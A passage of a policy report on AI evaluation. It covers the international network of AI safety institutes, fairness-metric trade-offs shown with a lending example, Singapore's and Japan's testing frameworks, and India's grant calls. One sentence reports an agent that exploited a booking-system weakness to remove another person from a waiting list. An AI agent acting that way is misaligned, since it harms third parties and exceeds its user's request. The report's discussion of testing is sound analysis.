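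In the meantime, individual institutes have published their own answers to some of the open questions, though these are not Network policy. France's institute advises evaluators with little money to ask which decision a result could change, and to start with a light test that shows whether a deeper one is worthwhile. Singapore's institute recommends testing whole systems in realistic surroundings, using fixed rules, language models and people together to grade them.

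### From guidance to formal standards

The guide could be used to develop formal standards, though the Network is not a standards body. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) compares three groups that could write standards for frontier AI.

| Who would write them | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
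| Institutes from the countries that signed the Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The joint AI committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for explaining how models work |

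The Network most resembles the first group, but it includes Kenya and has no separate seats for Germany and Italy. Fort suggests that such a group could draft a standard quickly and then submit it to the ISO/IEC committee. Each country has one representative body in ISO, so an institute would normally advise that body or supply an expert to a working group.

The committee's slowness is a serious drawback. It usually revises standards every five years, while the British institute's expert-level hacking tasks went from unsolved to mostly solved within one year. A standard that set procedures, such as keeping the final questions separate and reporting uncertainty, would last much longer than one that named particular benchmarks, which would soon be useless. Most of the rules in the Network's guide are procedural.

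The other difficulty is legitimacy. Fort expects countries outside the small group, especially China, to resist standards they did not help write. India sits on the ISO/IEC committee, so it could change or oppose a Network draft through its national standards body, but it would have more influence if it helped write the first version.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already calls for valid and reproducible evaluations. A company could follow the Network's guide to help show that its evaluations meet these criteria, without waiting for an ISO standard.

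### What members can safely share

Shared methods are easier to agree on than shared findings. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) divides information into three groups by how much harm a leak could do. It recommends that the British and American institutes freely share testing software, standards, definitions of incidents and advice on running an institute. They should decide case by case whether to share detailed test methods, forecasts, and results for models already on sale. They should not routinely share pre-release results, access to unreleased models, or companies' trade secrets with the whole Network.

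This rule seems right while companies give access voluntarily. If one institute leaked a rival's results, OpenAI or Anthropic might stop supplying models to all the institutes. But it also means Kenya or Japan may learn what a new model can do only when the public does. Thurnherr allows for closer sharing between pairs of institutes that trust each other.

Guidance from Canada's innovation department, ISED, is somewhat more open. *What information should AI evaluators share?* makes transparency the default and distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies and the developer. Evaluators could securely send methods for breaking a model's safeguards to its developer or to Network members, but should keep them from the public. They should also hold back many of their test questions so that developers cannot train on them.

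For everything else, the department wants enough detail, including any conflict of interest, for readers to judge a result. It gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The model might score from 74 to 89 per cent on similar questions, so another model's score of 87 per cent does not prove that it is better.

### Has the United States left in all but name?

Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that the United States has withdrawn from joint testing and that the Network's coordinating role is therefore "increasingly nominal". The paper appeared in April 2026, but its source for this point is a 2025 statement by the AI Now Institute, a research group, about the renaming of the British institute ten months before the San Diego meeting.

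The record of joint tests partly supports Rost. The United States helped lead the first test, contributed input and analysis to the second, and did not take part in the third. Two later joint tests each involved only two members. Singapore and South Korea ran one on data leaks, and Britain and the United States ran one on Kimi K3.

The claim about coordination is much weaker. The American centre hosted the San Diego meeting, where members reached the consensus they published in February. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), this consensus reflected many of the centre's own efforts, including its draft guidance on automated benchmarks. The Network's July guide lists the United States as a member and draws on that American draft at almost every step. It also refers readers to a joint British-American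 paper on analysing logs.

American aims have changed, however. NIST said the centre takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values" and "counter authoritarian influence", and that it would keep advocating for US interests. Other members can accept advice on logs and sample sizes whatever the motive behind it, but they may find it harder to agree on how to test propensities or fairness, because the choice of what to measure depends more on values.

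The Network also relies heavily on American research. It has run a large joint test without the Americans, but it has not yet written a guide without a draft from them. If the White House moved the US centre's staff to other work, the planned guidance on agents would probably suffer first.

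## How an ethical framework becomes a test

Two institutes may both endorse fairness but define it differently, and so reach opposite verdicts on the same system without either making a mistake. Anyone who writes an ethical framework for an institute, as India has invited outsiders to do, has to choose a definition before testing starts.

### Six steps from a principle to a result

Suppose a bank uses an AI tool to decide who gets a loan and promises that the tool will be fair. Turning that promise into a test with consequences takes six steps.

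| Step | What the bank has to decide | Kind of decision |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a meaning | Whether fairness means equal approval rates, equal chances for people who would repay, or something else | Ethical |
| Define the construct | Which groups to compare, and what counts as repaying | Both |
| Pick a metric | Which number best captures the construct | Mostly technical |
| Collect data | Whose records to use, and how many | Mostly technical |
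| Set a threshold | How large a gap between groups is acceptable | Ethical |
| Decide who acts on failure | Who can withdraw the tool, and who compensates applicants | Ethical and political |

A statistician can explain what each metric measures, but has no special authority on which one the bank owes its applicants. Steps that look technical also involve ethical choices. "Repaying" could mean never missing a payment or paying in full by the end, and the second definition is easier for people with irregular incomes to meet. To compare castes or religions, the bank must know which group each applicant belongs to, and some applicants will not want to say.

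The bank's data will also be incomplete, because a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Its records show how many approved applicants repaid, but not how many refused applicants would have. To fill this gap, the bank would have to lend to some people the tool would turn down, or estimate the number.

The Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Bias and Fairness Guidebook* sets out a similar order for testing. Testers identify the protected groups, define success for each, collect the data and calculate the metrics. Then they check whether the differences are statistically significant and look at combinations of characteristics, such as older women. The order matters because a bank that calculates every metric before choosing one can pick whichever makes its tool look best.

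### One lending tool, five measures

The bank's tool receives applications from 100 people in each of two groups. In group A, 60 would repay a loan, and in group B, 40 would. The tool approves 60 people from group A, of whom 48 repay, and 40 from group B, of whom 32 repay.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, out of all applicants | 60% | 40% | No |
| Repay, out of those approved | 80% | 80% | Yes |
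| Approved, out of those who would repay | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| Approved, out of those who would not repay | 30% | 13% | No |
| Would have repaid, out of those refused | 30% | 13% | No |

The bank can defend this tool because approved applicants are equally likely to repay in both groups, and applicants who would repay are equally likely to get a loan. But people in group B get loans at only 0.67 times the rate of people in group A. Applicants in group A can also complain, because 30 per cent of those the bank refused would have repaid.

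The fourth row is the hardest to judge because the percentages don't show what happens to people who default. People who will not repay are more than twice as likely to get a loan if they belong to group A. If defaulting does them little harm, the tool favours group A, but if they lose their homes, it harms that group more.

One equation links these rates, as Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017):

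FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the base rate, the share of a group's applicants who would repay. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of approved applicants who repay. FNR, the false negative rate, is the tool's refusal rate among people who would repay. FPR, the false positive rate, is its approval rate among people who would not repay. For group A, FPR is 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.30. For group B, only the first factor changes, so FPR is 0.67 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.13.

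Because the groups have different base rates, the bank cannot make the other three rates all equal across them. To cut group A's wrongful approval rate to 13 per cent while keeping repayment among approved applicants at 80 per cent, it could approve only about 27 people from group A and would refuse about 39 who would have repaid, compared with 12 now. If it instead set both error rates at 20 per cent in both groups, 86 per cent of approved applicants in group A would repay but only 73 per cent in group B, so approval would no longer indicate the same chance of repayment in each group.

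### Why a better algorithm does not settle it

Chouldechova worked out the equation during a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova examined records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both sides were right about the numbers. Because 51 per cent of the black defendants and 39 per cent of the white defendants had reoffended, a tool that satisfied Northpointe's test had to fail ProPublica's.

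The consequences depend on what a court does with the rating. Suppose a high-risk rating adds two years to a sentence, and the share of non-reoffenders who get that rating is 20 percentage points higher in one group than in the other. Non-reoffenders in the first group would then serve 0.4 years longer on average. But if the rating leads to extra support instead of punishment, as it does with some tools, the first group would get more help. For this reason, Chouldechova called fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

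Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for tools that give a probability instead of a yes or no. In the lending case, they would require three things:

- Among people with a score of, say, 70 per cent, 70 per cent repay in each group. This is called calibration.
- People who would repay get the same average score in both groups.
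- People who would not repay get the same average score in both groups.

Algebra shows why these conflict. Let *y* be the average score of people who would repay and *x* the average score of those who would not. Calibration means that a group's average score equals its base rate, *p*, so *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, or *x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*). If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups but *p* is not, the equation can hold for both only when *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, which means the tool would have to predict every applicant's behaviour perfectly.

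All three conditions can therefore hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that even meeting the conditions approximately requires coming close to one of those two cases. The result also applies to human loan officers who estimate the chance of repayment, so a bank can't avoid it by using them instead of a tool. Even a perfect tool would fail a test of equal approval rates, because it would approve 60 people from group A and 40 from group B.

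Despite these results, some tools are less fair than others. A test can expose those that do badly on every measure. More accurate prediction also reduces the conflict. If 95 per cent of approved applicants repaid instead of 80 per cent, and the tool still approved 80 per cent of those who would repay, wrongful approvals would fall to about 6 per cent in group A and 3 per cent in group B.

The base rates may also be misleading. Kleinberg and colleagues describe recidivism as a future arrest, which is not quite the same as a future crime. If the police watch one neighbourhood more closely, its residents will have more arrests for the same behaviour. The measured construct then differs from the intended one, an error the Network's guidance warns against. Similarly, if the bank has charged group B higher interest, it may have caused some of the difference in repayment itself.

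### How large a gap is too large?

The tool fails if the bank requires group B's approval rate to be at least 0.8 of group A's, but passes if the bank requires only 0.65. Neither threshold follows from the mathematics. A legislature or regulator can set one for all banks, but otherwise each bank sets its own and has an obvious reason to be lenient.

The number of applicants also matters. With 100 people in each group, the 20-point gap in approval rates has a margin of error of about 14 points, so it is probably real. The gap in wrongful approvals is about 17 points, but its margin of error is about the same size because it is based on only the 40 people in group A and 60 in group B who would not repay. A careful tester would want more data before accusing the bank on that measure, though an indifferent bank could use the same uncertainty as an excuse to do nothing.

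### AI Verify lets the owner choose

Singapore's AI Verify is a voluntary testing framework that covers 11 principles:

- transparency;
- explainability;
- reproducibility;
- safety;
- security;
- robustness;
- fairness;
- data governance;
- accountability;
- human agency and oversight;
- inclusive growth, and the well-being of society and the environment.

The government launched it as a pilot in 2022. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* dates the current version, which added generative AI, to 29 May 2025. The foundation is a subsidiary of IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator.

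The *AI Verify Testing Framework For Traditional and Generative AI* divides each principle into outcomes, the processes that should achieve them, and the evidence that a company followed each process. For fairness, one outcome is a strategy for choosing metrics that suit the system's purpose. The process is to consider using a decision tree to choose the metrics, and the evidence is a document that records the choice. The company marks each process check as "yes", "no" or "not applicable".

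The framework also includes technical tests. The AI Verify Foundation's software checks traditional models for fairness, explainability and robustness, according to its *AI Verify Testing Toolkit*. Companies can use a separate tool, Project Moonshot, to run benchmarks on generative AI and try to provoke harmful answers.

The lending example shows how much the company's choice of measures matters. AI Verify offers ten measures of equality for systems that sort people into categories. The bank's tool treats the two groups equally on four of them and unequally on six. Several of the measures duplicate others, since the share of good borrowers the tool approves, for example, determines the share it refuses. The ten results therefore contain no more information than the five rows of the table. A bank could truthfully report only the four equal results.

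AI Verify guards against this to some extent. The company should identify sensitive characteristics in line with the law and its own values and, where feasible, consult the affected communities about the correct definition of fairness. After launch, it should keep monitoring the metrics, listen to the people affected and offer them redress if it can. If the system's performance falls below a threshold, administrators may need to pause it and review the decisions it has already made.

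But the company that owns the system still chooses the metric and the threshold. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) stated that the toolkit had "no pass or fail". For generative AI, the people who judge whether a score is acceptable include the system's owner, the product manager and the risk team, and the first two may want to launch. A process check can confirm that a bank wrote down its reasons, but not that the reasons were good.

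Singapore has since made it easier to get an outside opinion. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reports that IMDA announced the first five accredited testing firms on 14 October. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation* says that accreditation shows a firm's competence within a stated scope and does not guarantee that a system is safe. An accredited firm could check the bank's arithmetic and point out the six unequal results, but it could not decide which result should count unless the bank or a regulator gave it that authority.

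The new toolkit Chee describes for AI agents covers both how an agent reached its result and whether the result was right. In a recent case in Australia, a user asked an agent to book a gym class. The agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed somebody else from the waiting list. A test that only checked for a successful booking could have passed the agent. To check its methods as well, testers have to decide how an agent should treat people other than its user, which is again an ethical choice.

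### Japan's guide gives testers questions

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2026), a guide to evaluation perspectives, is closer to a list of topics than a checklist with evidence. The current version, 1.20, appeared on 7 July and is for managers who develop AI systems or provide them to customers.

The institute began with the Japanese government's AI guidelines for business, which contain ten common principles. It kept six of these as the key elements of AI safety: human-centredness, safety, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. It then used these elements and foreign documents to derive ten perspectives for evaluating systems built on large language models, including control of harmful output, fairness and inclusion, robustness, and data quality. For each perspective, it describes what counts as success and gives example questions for testers.

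For fairness and inclusion, success means that the system's output is free of bias and easy to understand. One example question is whether an image generator mostly draws men when a user asks for an engineer. A tester can turn this into a metric by requesting 200 pictures and counting the women. The summary of version 1.20 includes no pass mark, so the tester must decide whether the right share of women is half, the share among real engineers, or something in between.

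The 2026 revision dealt mainly with agents. The institute's team collected more than 200 descriptions of risks from 34 documents, sorted them by impact and by the part of an agent system they concerned, and turned them into evaluation questions. They added the topic "observation and control", with two new perspectives on an agent's autonomous behaviour and its interaction with its surroundings. They also added a fairness question on whether testers can see an agent gradually accumulating one-sided information from past conversations. A single test before release would probably miss this, and the guide recommends repeated evaluation.

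The developers or providers normally do the evaluation themselves, though the Japan AI Safety Institute also recommends involving experts who did not work on the system. The guide would be of limited use for the bank's tool because it covers systems that contain a language model, and a simple credit-scoring program has none. It also focuses on effects on users and connected systems, but the user of a lending tool may be a bank clerk rather than the applicant, who bears the consequences.

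The Japanese definition of fairness does, however, acknowledge the problem in the lending example. According to the English edition of the previous version, the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), developers should try to eliminate unfair bias but recognise that some biases are unavoidable. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem gives a mathematical reason to expect that some bias will remain. Developers must then judge whether the remaining bias is acceptable, given human rights and cultural diversity, but the definition does not provide for anyone outside the company to make that judgement.

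### Are principles enough?

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, counted at least 84 public and private initiatives that had produced AI principles. They seemed to be converging on something close to the four classic principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt thought the resemblance misleading, because AI development lacks four things that medicine has:

- common aims and a duty to put the interests of the people served first;
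- a long professional history with settled norms;
- proven methods for turning principles into practice;
- strong legal and professional accountability.

A doctor and a patient usually both want the patient to recover, and a doctor who betrays that aim can lose the right to practise. A developer at the bank works for an employer whose interests may conflict with those of applicants, and no professional body can bar the developer from practising. Mittelstadt therefore warned against celebrating agreement on principles that "hide deep political and normative disagreement". The lending example supports this warning, since two banks could sign the same fairness principle but adopt tests that cannot both be passed.

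The gap between principle and practice was already well known. *From What to How* (2019), a review of ethics tools, called it large and attributed it to complexity, subjectivity and a lack of standardisation, among other causes. The review still considered the principles useful, however fragile the agreement on them, because people would find it harder to design AI systems together without a common framework. If a bank and its applicants disagree about approval rates, for example, a shared framework helps them recognise that the dispute is about fairness.

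*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) comes closer to a direct reply. It cites Mittelstadt and accepts that the industry lacks proven methods, but proposes using a company's declared principles as a "North Star" for internal audits. Before release, auditors would ask how the system might fail to meet each principle. This makes vague principles more useful, because a company that has publicly promised fairness has to explain to its auditors what it meant. But an internal auditor still reports to the company, so the proposal does less to address Mittelstadt's fourth point.

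Since 2019, governments have done the most about the third point. AI Verify and the Japanese guide are methods for turning principles into practice, although few such frameworks come with evidence that using them makes AI systems fairer. Singapore is also trying to supply the missing standards. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes a proposed ISO/IEC standard for benchmarking and red teaming generative AI, which builds on AI Verify and is meant to make results easier to reproduce and compare. The EU's AI Act has gone further on accountability than either framework because it is backed by fines. The first point has changed the least, since a lender and a borrower still want different things.

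Mittelstadt's argument is about institutions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) ran an experiment on the narrower question of whether reading a code of ethics changes what developers say they would do. For *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, they recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. They used the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing. Participants imagined joining a company as lead developer and responded to 11 short dilemmas on subjects such as collecting user data, copying a former employer's work, and writing software that cheats an emissions test. For each, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

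The researchers told about half the participants, chosen at random, that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture, and showed them a short version of it. They told the others only that the company had strong ethical standards. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any of the 11 dilemmas, among either students or professionals. Leaving out two students who had barely looked at the code did not change this result.

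This result counts against the idea that giving developers a code will change their decisions, but the experiment had limits. The comparison group was also reminded about ethics, so the experiment measured only what the code adds to a general reminder, which may be less than its effect on people who get no reminder. It was also too small to rule out moderate effects. On the question about user data, 29 per cent of the students and professionals who had the code chose the first answer, compared with 41 per cent of those who didn't. That gap could be due to chance, but a real effect of that size would matter to a company with thousands of developers. The participants also had no deadline or manager, and a code might have more or less effect on developers who do.

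Earlier research was more favourable to codes. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies from other fields in which people with a code made fewer unethical decisions, and two that found no significant effect. They modelled their own experiment on one of those two, a study of business students. The evidence is therefore mixed, and codes may simply have less effect on software developers.

One result from the experiment suggests that real cases might work better. Nineteen of the students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and pollute less during it. None of the nineteen said they would write the cheating software, but some of the other students said they would. The researchers did not control which students knew about the scandal, so those who followed the news may have been more careful to begin with. Still, the finding suggests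 that an ethical framework should include real cases in which a system did harm and somebody faced consequences for it, and a funder could easily ask applicants for them.

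## India's calls for ethical and evaluation frameworks

The Indian government asked outsiders for ethical AI frameworks in December 2023 and again in December 2024. It funded 13 projects from the two calls but has listed only one under an ethics heading, a software tool that measures fairness. It has also invited proposals for stress-testing tools, and its AI safety institute has looked for partners to do its technical work.

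### Who issued each call

| Call | Issued by | Opened | Closed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI | IndiaAI | 22 December 2023 | 4 February 2024 | Eight projects |
| Safe and trusted AI | IndiaAI | 10 December 2024 | 9 February 2025 | Five projects |
| Partners for the safety institute | The institute, through IndiaAI | 9 May 2025 | 9 July 2025, after an extension | No public list of partners |
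| Stress-testing tools | IndiaAI | – | – | None among the 13 projects counted in July 2026 |

IndiaAI, a division under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), opened the 2023 and 2024 calls before India had a safety institute. The electronics minister announced the institute at the end of January 2025 (IndiaAI, *India Takes the Lead*, 2025), about ten days before the 2024 call closed. According to the ministry's press release (MeitY, 2025), the IndiaAI Mission would incubate the institute, and partners would take up projects under the mission's "Safe and Trusted" pillar. Other officials had already chosen the first eight projects in that pillar, so those projects are a poor guide to the institute's own research priorities.

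IndiaAI advertised the 2023 call's grants under an earlier national AI programme, and applications closed a month before India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission on 7 March 2024. None of the call's ten themes concerns cyber-attacks by AI, weapons or loss of control, the subjects the British institute worked on from the beginning.

### What the ministry meant by an ethical framework

In its *Call for Expression of Interest on Responsible AI*, MeitY offered to fund ten projects and described ten themes, three of which deal with ethics or governance as a whole.

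| Theme | What the ministry wanted | Its examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical AI frameworks | A structured approach to make AI respect human values, fairness, transparency and accountability, and avoid discrimination | The European Commission's ethics guidelines; an initiative of the engineering association IEEE |
| AI ethical certifications | A formal process to confirm that a system, service or organisation follows established ethical principles | None |
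| AI governance testing frameworks | A structured way to check compliance with policies, ethical guidelines and regulations | Singapore's AI Verify |

A hospital buying a diagnostic tool could use an ethical framework to decide what to ask about the tool, such as whether patients can refuse it, and a governance test to check whether the supplier had followed its own rules. A certificate would save the staff some of this work if they trusted whoever issued it.

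The themes also depend on each other. Ethical principles must be chosen before a system can be certified against them, but the ministry invited proposals for all ten themes at once. The government did not release its own seven principles until November 2025, so a team that designed a certificate in 2024 had to take its principles from elsewhere or write them itself.

The other seven themes are more technical:

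- machine unlearning, which makes a trained model forget wrong or harmful data;
- synthetic data, which developers can use when real records are scarce, biased or private;
- tools that measure the fairness of algorithms;
- ways to reduce bias;
- ways to protect privacy;
- methods for explaining a model's decisions;
- tools for auditing algorithms.

For most of these, the ministry named existing techniques or products. Its examples of fairness tools were IBM's AI Fairness 360, Google's What-If Tool and Microsoft's Fairlearn. It wanted Indian tools that suited the country's "socio-economic realities", but the only characteristics its descriptions name are race and gender, and they do not mention caste, religion or Indian languages.

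### Applying for a grant

Universities, research organisations with degree courses, start-ups and companies could apply. An academic team needed an existing laboratory, relevant publications and a lead investigator from the regular faculty. A start-up had to be at least two years old and a company at least five. Indian citizens or people of Indian origin had to own at least 51 per cent of the business, which could not be a subsidiary of a foreign corporation. Foreign companies also appear in the same list, with no explanation of how one could meet the ownership rule.

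These conditions suited software developers. A university's law or philosophy department might write a good ethical framework, but it would rarely have a laboratory with workstations and servers. Non-profit organisations had no category of their own, although the ministry encouraged applicants to work with civil society.

Applicants filled in a form of no more than 15 to 20 pages. They could propose several projects if they ranked them. A committee of experts would then consider eleven questions in five groups:

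- **Alignment:** Does the project promote fair and ethical AI, and is its contribution clear?
- **Innovation and impact:** Is the approach new, and is it likely to make a significant difference?
- **Collaboration:** Do universities, industry and civil society work together well on the project, and have the partners done so before?
- **Feasibility:** Can the team finish within two years, on a realistic and justified budget?
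- **Measurement:** Are there clear milestones, and metrics for the project's impact?

The ministry published no weights for these groups, no pass mark and no names of reviewers. It wrote that the evaluation would focus on the "capability, track record, and capacity" of the institutions, but only one of the eleven questions, the one on earlier collaboration between the partners, concerns track record. Applicants therefore could not tell whether the committee would rank a new team with an excellent idea above an established laboratory with an ordinary one.

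The questions do not cover who will use the result after the funding ends, or whether the people affected by AI had any part in the design. Both matter for an ethical framework. A research team has no more right than the bank in the lending example to choose a definition of fairness alone.

The terms gave the government a good deal of control. Grantees could spend the money only on the approved project and had to return what they did not need. They could not pass the work to another institution. They needed IndiaAI's permission to take money from any other agency for the same project, and its prior approval to work with a foreign person, university or company. A team that wanted to adapt AI Verify with help from Singapore would have needed this approval, even though the ministry had presented AI Verify as a model.

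The ministry's most senior official or IndiaAI's chief executive had the final decision in a dispute, and the ministry could also change the grant terms. If researchers found that a government system discriminated and the ministry objected to their work, they would have had no independent arbiter under those terms.

The call does not require grantees to publish their tools or findings, though it refers them to a separate document for detailed terms. In June 2025, IndiaAI's chief operating officer, Kavita Bhatia, promised to release the finished tools as open-source software, according to Elets eGov's *India to roll out four responsible AI solutions on AIKosh this September* (2025). This promise is useful but would be easier to enforce as a condition of the grant.

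### Eight projects from ten themes

IndiaAI announced eight winners in October 2024, more than eight months after applications closed. NDTV reported that IndiaAI had received more than 2,000 proposals, a figure that comes from the ministry. *IndiaAI Mission selects eight projects to enhance ethical AI development* repeats the official wording, so the press reports do not independently confirm the figure.

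The figure of 2,000 proposals is uncertain. The 2024 call drew only "more than 400", although it stayed open for 61 days instead of 44. The earlier total may include incomplete forms or several projects from the same applicant, and the wider range of themes may also have attracted more people. MeitY's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), a reply to a parliamentary question that December, gives application numbers for two other competitions (900 and 263) but none for this call. If the figure of 2,000 is right, only about one proposal in 250 succeeded, and the committee may have received up to 40,000 pages.

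The annex to the same parliamentary answer lists the winners. In the table, IIT and NIT stand for the Indian Institutes of Technology and National Institutes of Technology, and TEC is the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, the technical arm of the government's telecoms department.

| Theme in the call | Holder | Project |
|---|---|---|
| Machine unlearning | IIT Jodhpur | Unlearning in generative foundation models |
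| Synthetic data generation | IIT Roorkee | Synthetic data to reduce bias in data sets, and a framework for reducing bias in machine learning |
| Algorithm fairness tools | No award under this name | – |
| Bias mitigation | NIT Raipur | Reducing bias in health care systems |
| Ethical AI frameworks | No separate award | – |
| Privacy | IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad and TEC | Robust privacy-preserving models |
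| Explainable AI | Defence Institute of Advanced Technology, Pune, and Mindgraph Technology | Explainable and privacy-preserving AI for security |
| Ethical certifications | IIIT Delhi and TEC | Tools for assessing the fairness of an AI model |
| Governance testing | Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham and TEC | Track-LLM, on transparency and risk assessment for large language models |
| Algorithmic auditing | Civic Data Labs | ParakhAI, an open-source framework and toolkit for participatory auditing |

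TEC is a partner in three of the eight projects. A government technical centre can be a good partner because it may be able to turn a research tool into a standard. But the committee was spending public money on another public body, and outsiders could not check the committee's independence without knowing who its members were.

ParakhAI may be closer to an ethical framework than its heading suggests. In a participatory audit, the people affected by a system help examine it. Such an audit of the lending tool could let refused applicants argue about which kind of error matters most. The ministry lists only the project's title, so it is unclear how much influence ParakhAI would give those applicants.

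### What became of the ethics theme

Official lists give the ethics award different names, sometimes in the same document. The main text of the December 2024 answer to parliament lists "Ethical AI Frameworks" among the eight themes, but the annex uses "AI Ethical Certification Framework". A Press Information Bureau release from the same day, *Opportunity for Indian Academic and R&D Institutes, Startups, Autonomous bodies & Companies* (2024), uses "AI Ethical Certification". The state broadcaster, News On AIR (2024), had used "Ethical AI Frameworks" in October. In March 2025, the ministry repeated the mismatch in another parliamentary answer, *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (MeitY, 2025).

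Each list has eight entries and seven match, so the remaining entry in each, though named differently, must be the same project, the fairness tool from IIIT Delhi and TEC. The government did not fund a separate ethical framework.

"Certification" is the better description of the tool, given its history. In January 2022, *Fairness Score and Process Standardization* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Agarwal, 2022) proposed a single score for the fairness of an AI system and a procedure for issuing fairness certificates. One of the three Agarwals worked at TEC. TEC later used this Fairness Score in its standard for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems. It also signed an agreement with IIIT Delhi on trustworthy AI, which OpenGov Asia's *India advancing responsible AI* describes as focused on bias and fairness assessment. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) confirms that the ministry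 funded a tool based on the TEC standard.

The winning project built on an idea that a government engineer had published almost two years before the call, which probably made it a safe choice. The team had a method, a standard and an official partner, while a group developing an ethical framework from scratch would have had to promise measurable milestones without knowing what the work would produce.

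The standard's main novelty is its Fairness Score, which combines several metrics into one number. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* found this feature missing from the available open-source tools. A single number makes systems easier to compare, but it is also the standard's weak point because it doesn't show which kind of unfairness a system has, and whoever writes the formula decides how much each kind counts. The five measures for the lending tool had gaps between the two groups of 20, 0, 0, 17 and 17 percentage points, a plain average of about 11. Another tool with an 11-point gap on every measure would get the same average, but it would treat people who would repay their loans differently depending on their group, which the first tool does not.

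A fairness score can show that a welfare department's software rejects one group more often than another, but it cannot help officials decide whether software should make the decision at all, who may overrule it, or how a rejected family can appeal. An ethical framework should cover these questions too. They will come up often, since IndiaAI has identified 762 possible uses of AI across 62 ministries, according to *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs*.

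The government eventually got its national principles from an official committee, which, unlike a university grantee, can speak for the government. But someone still has to write the questions and procedures for applying those principles in a hospital or a welfare office.

### The 2024 call paid mostly for deepfake detection

The ministry asked for ethical frameworks again in December 2024. ThePrint's *MeiTY's IndiaAI seeks proposals for ethical AI use, deepfake detection* set the call against a wider debate about whether India should regulate AI. This time there were five themes:

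- watermarks and labels for AI-generated content;
- ethical AI frameworks;
- risk assessment and management, especially for public services;
- stress-testing tools;
- deepfake detection.

The description of an ethical framework was shorter than before. The ministry asked applicants to "establish AI frameworks that align with global standards", so that AI respects human values and promotes fairness. It did not name the standards. Aligning with global standards is also in tension with the funding's stated aim of developing Indian tools for Indian conditions.

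The Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025) announced five winners eight months after applications closed.

| Theme in the award list | Holder | Project | Theme in the call? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake detection | IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras | Saakshya, a framework for detecting and governing deepfakes | Yes |
| Deepfake detection | IIT Mandi and the forensic service of Himachal Pradesh | AI Vishleshak, for faked audio, video and signatures | Yes |
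| Deepfake detection | IIT Kharagpur | Real-time detection of faked voices | Yes |
| Bias mitigation | Digital Futures Lab and Karya | Measuring gender bias in language models for agriculture | No |
| Penetration testing and evaluation | Globals ITES and IIIT Dharwad | Anvil, for attacking generative AI to find its weaknesses | No |

Only one of the five advertised themes appears in the award list, and it received three of the five grants. The other two grants are listed under headings that were not in the call. Anvil probably entered as a stress-testing tool. The gender bias project could have entered under ethical frameworks, a theme whose description mentions fairness, but the ministry has not said so. No award is listed under watermarking or risk management, though Track-LLM, from the previous round, deals partly with risk assessment.

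The ministry has not explained its choices. Deepfakes were a visible problem, and a detector is easy to judge because reviewers can measure what share of fakes it catches and how often it wrongly flags genuine recordings. An ethical framework has no comparable error rate. A detector can also have an obvious customer, such as the forensic service that is a partner in AI Vishleshak. If the committee asked for measurable milestones and quantitative metrics, as in 2023, it would have favoured detectors even without intending to. The ethics proposals may also have been weak, but nobody outside the committee can check.

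Of the five projects, the one on gender bias is closest to the original idea of an ethical framework. A language model that advises farmers might respond as if anyone asking about land or machinery were a man. The team plans to create public benchmarks so that others can run the same test, and the project's title also includes the phrase "fair data work". The project covers one kind of unfairness in one sector, which may be more useful to a developer than another general statement about human values.

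### A narrower call for stress-testing tools

IndiaAI later asked for stress-testing tools separately. In IndiaAI's *Call for Expression of Interest on Stress Testing Tool*, it wanted software that shows how an AI system behaves in bad conditions such as natural disasters, cyber-attacks or corrupted data. Each proposal had to cover at least two of four areas:

- **Data and model behaviour:** for example, whether a model copes with noisy recordings or with sentences that mix two languages.
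- **Systems and operations:** whether a service survives a surge of users, a weak connection or the failure of something it depends on.
- **Safety and fairness:** whether harmful answers increase under stress, and whether smaller language communities suffer more than others.
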